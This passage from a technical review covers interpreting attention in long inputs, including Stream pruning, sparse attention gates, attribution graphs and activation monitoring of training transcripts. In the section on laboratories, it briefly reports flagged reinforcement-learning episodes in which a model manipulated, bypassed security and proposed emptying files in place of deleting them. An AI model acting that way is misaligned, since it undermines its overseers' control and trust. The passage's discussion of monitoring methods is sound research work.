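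Their most informative experiment used a 1,000-token input with the needle near the middle. The model retrieved the needle with *k* = 6 but not with *k* = 3. Subtracting one set of masks from the other left only the links present when retrieval worked. The needle's information appeared to take two routes to the output, one through two blocks shortly after the needle and the other through the last few blocks of the text. A researcher who looked only at the last row of each grid would miss a short intermediate stop like the one in the first route.

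Stream did worse with needles near the end of longer texts, and retrieval failed above 8,000 tokens at some pruning levels. (The paper's formula for the pruning level contradicts its description of which settings prune more, so it is unclear how severe the pruning was.) Rosser and colleagues explain that every query block keeps the same number of key blocks, *k*, so queries late in the input lose a larger share of the blocks before them. This explanation seems incomplete, because the question comes at the end wherever the needle is. Early needles may have an advantage because many of the tokens after them have fewer blocks to select from and can pass the information on. Letting *k* grow along the input, as Rosser and colleagues propose, would test this.

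They also applied Stream to reasoning that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote while solving mathematics problems. This builds on work by Bogdan and colleagues, who introduced the term "thought anchor" for a step that has an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that later text attends strongly to such steps, and call the attention heads that concentrate on a few of them "receiver heads".

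Stream pruned 97% to 99% of the links in reasoning of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and kept the same attention peaks as the full grids. The strongest peaks were at the setup of the problem and the final answer. Rosser and colleagues think attention sinks probably explain the first, and attention to nearby text the second, so neither peak is good evidence of an important thought. Longer reasoning also had peaks where the model made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked its work, while in shorter reasoning the calculations stood out.

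Receiver heads, which give a few blocks of text far more attention than the rest, became harder to identify as the text grew, and the method picked out different heads at different lengths. The model may use different heads at different lengths, or the measure may be unreliable because the number of blocks and the content of the reasoning also change with length. Repeating the analysis on one fixed piece of reasoning, with neutral text added before it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

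All these tests used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Stream also leaves out MLPs, and Rosser and colleagues say they make no causal claims based on it.

### Training a model to use fewer links

Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less to trace. Draye and colleagues add a gate to every attention link. Each gate is either open or closed, and the match between query and key determines how likely it is to open. Training penalises the expected number of open gates, but the penalty weakens whenever the model's predictions get worse than a set limit. The retrained models use less than half a percent of their attention links.

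This makes circuits much smaller. On the task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. The gates also nearly eliminated attention to the first token from the sixth layer on. That fits the evidence from gated attention that attending to a sink lets a head do nothing, since closing all of a head's gates has the same effect.

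In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens, training one version with sparse attention and another on the same texts with ordinary attention. The sparse version scored 91.9% on a needle test, against 91.8% for the ordinary one, and 92.2% on finding a passkey, against 92.5%. The researchers measured only accuracy and didn't trace a circuit at that length. They describe interpreting models at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

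The sparse Llama used about 0.4% of its links, almost the same share as OLMo, which was trained on 512-token inputs. The models differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the share shrinks as inputs grow, so the earlier estimate of about two billion links per head at a million tokens may be roughly right.

The simpler circuit also belongs to a different model. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. The overlap between individual links was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they want a model that is easier to understand and aren't trying to preserve the old circuits. Someone who wants to explain an existing model's answer therefore can't rely on a sparse copy, though a company could use the sparse model itself.

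### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs include the MLPs that Stream leaves out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed them at Anthropic on a small research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the output of the model's MLPs using a few active features. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation.
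2. Run a prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and add corrections so that every activation matches the original model's.
3. Freeze the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its own strength multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the answer.

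Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for the small model predicted the same next token as the original model only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. The graph doesn't explain the corrections, and on one deliberately garbled prompt nearly everything was a correction. Long inputs might cause the same problem if the transcoder was trained on shorter texts, as they did to a small extent for the SAEs in Llama Scope.

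Ameisen and colleagues don't state a maximum prompt length, but they give enough detail to estimate how the computation grows with length. About a hundred features are active at each token, so a 10-token prompt has about 1,000 active features and a million-token prompt would have about 100 million. The full graph requires a separate backward pass through the model for each one. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but a million-token prompt would still have about 10 million left.

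For longer prompts, researchers can trace back from the answer, following the most influential features first, and stop after a chosen number of features. This keeps the graph readable at any prompt length. However, the features left out count as unexplained, so a graph of 1,000 features could miss much more of a long input than of a short one.

A more basic problem is that freezing attention leaves out why the model attended to a particular word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission made many of their graphs essentially useless. The omission would be worse on long inputs, where choosing the right passage among thousands is often the hardest part of the task.

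### Explaining why a head attends where it does

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called explaining attention the core remaining problem. They also found that a single head is often the wrong unit to study. When they restricted each attention feature to one head, the description needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention. The query and the key both come from residual-stream vectors that an SAE can break into features, so the attention score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

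score = sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of *a_i* *b_j* *M_ij* + terms for biases and errors

Here *a_i* is the strength of feature *i* at the query token, *b_j* is the strength of feature *j* at the key token, and *M_ij* is how strongly the head matches the two. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to every connection in the graph, so researchers can see which heads to examine.

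In the Aunt Sally prompt, two kinds of match drew attention to "Sally", one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to compute attention. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

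This is much closer to an explanation, but the examples are at most a few sentences long. In a novel, the same features might be active on the names of a dozen aunts, so the model would need something else to choose between them. Kamath and colleagues mention this possibility and leave the role of position for later work. In models with rotary encoding, the strength of each match also changes with distance, so *M_ij* would need recalculating for each pair of tokens.

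How much attention "Sally" gets also depends on the scores of the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can break those scores down too, but they have to inspect them by hand to find which ones matter. With 50 active features at each token, explaining one head's attention from the last token of a million-token input would involve 2.5 billion feature pairs. Computing the ordinary scores first and breaking down only the top 20 would reduce this to 50,000 pairs.

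Other methods make circuits easier to trace or read. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, using a single run and no transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) reads attribution graphs automatically by grouping their contents and describing the groups. Its test case asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had already worked out by hand that the model first retrieves the state and then its capital.

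*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups and labels features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts, then checks the labels with more than 45,000 interventions. It notes that graphs contain thousands of features even for short prompts, so automatic reading will be essential for long ones. But labeling features from a few short prompts assumes that they keep their meaning, and the direction for true statements in Gemma 3 27B sometimes changed meaning during a conversation.

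### What laboratories do with long transcripts

Companies already train agents that produce long records of their work, so they can't wait for complete circuits before using interpretability tools. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experimenting with attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools in its safety assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic carried out large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

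*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos system card, describes software that flagged transcripts in which selected features reached the 99th percentile of activation. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. In one episode, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest".

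This method searches a long transcript for a passage that someone should read, and it doesn't need a circuit. A researcher could then trace the computation over the few sentences around it. The feature doesn't show why the model acted as it did, and a feature that is active on the word "dishonest" may represent only the word's meaning. If the software scores a transcript by its highest activation, it will also flag longer transcripts more often by chance, for the same reason that taking the maximum gave the Gemini probes more false alarms. Comparing transcripts of similar length would avoid this.

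Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn activations into text, partly because the output of SAEs and attribution graphs is hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A sentence about an activation is much quicker to read than a list of features. But a million-token transcript has a million activations at every layer, so a researcher still needs a way to choose which to read. The description of an activation also doesn't identify the earlier passage the information came from.

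### Does a sparse trace explain the answer?

Suppose Stream keeps 4% of the links in a long input, and the model still gives the right answer. This shows more than where attention fell, because the model ran without the other 96%. The remaining links, together with the unpruned early layers and all the MLPs, were enough to produce the tokens that Rosser and colleagues checked. The comparison between *k* = 3 and *k* = 6 also shows that some of the extra links made the difference between failure and success. For a simple lookup, the route from the needle to the answer is a large part of the explanation.

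But two matching tokens are a weak test of whether the computation is the same. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a model that best reproduces its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation of one answer, but it also means that a trace can pass Stream's test while leaving out most of what the model computes. However, Rosser and colleagues found that once two tokens matched, the rest of the output usually did too, so on their tasks the test is more reliable than it sounds.

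Pruning can also change the computation the researcher wants to explain. In HiP, the softmax covers only the links that survive, so removing the other links raises their weights. In the earlier worked example, where the right key got 2% of the weight among a million tokens, keeping that key and 4% of the tokens overall would raise its weight to 36%. The pruned model could then find a needle that the full model misses, and the trace would show a working route that was too weak to matter in the original run. Draye and colleagues apply their gates after the softmax, so closing a link removes its weight without raising the others.

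This problem grows as the full model spreads its attention across more tokens instead of concentrating it on the needle, so it is worse on the hardest long inputs. Researchers could reduce it by keeping the original attention weights on the surviving links and setting the rest to zero. If the model still answered correctly, they could be more confident that it used those links in the original run.

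Researchers would also need to check that the traced links are necessary and carry the right information. One test would remove only those links from the full model and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random links that receive as much attention. Another would replace a five-digit code in the needle with a different code that splits into the same number of tokens, then patch the traced links from the second run into the first. If the model switched to the second code, the links would be carrying the code itself. Needle tests make this patching feasible on long inputs because the two prompts match token for token except at the code. Running both tests on the same needle at 1,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens would show whether the route stays the same as the input grows.
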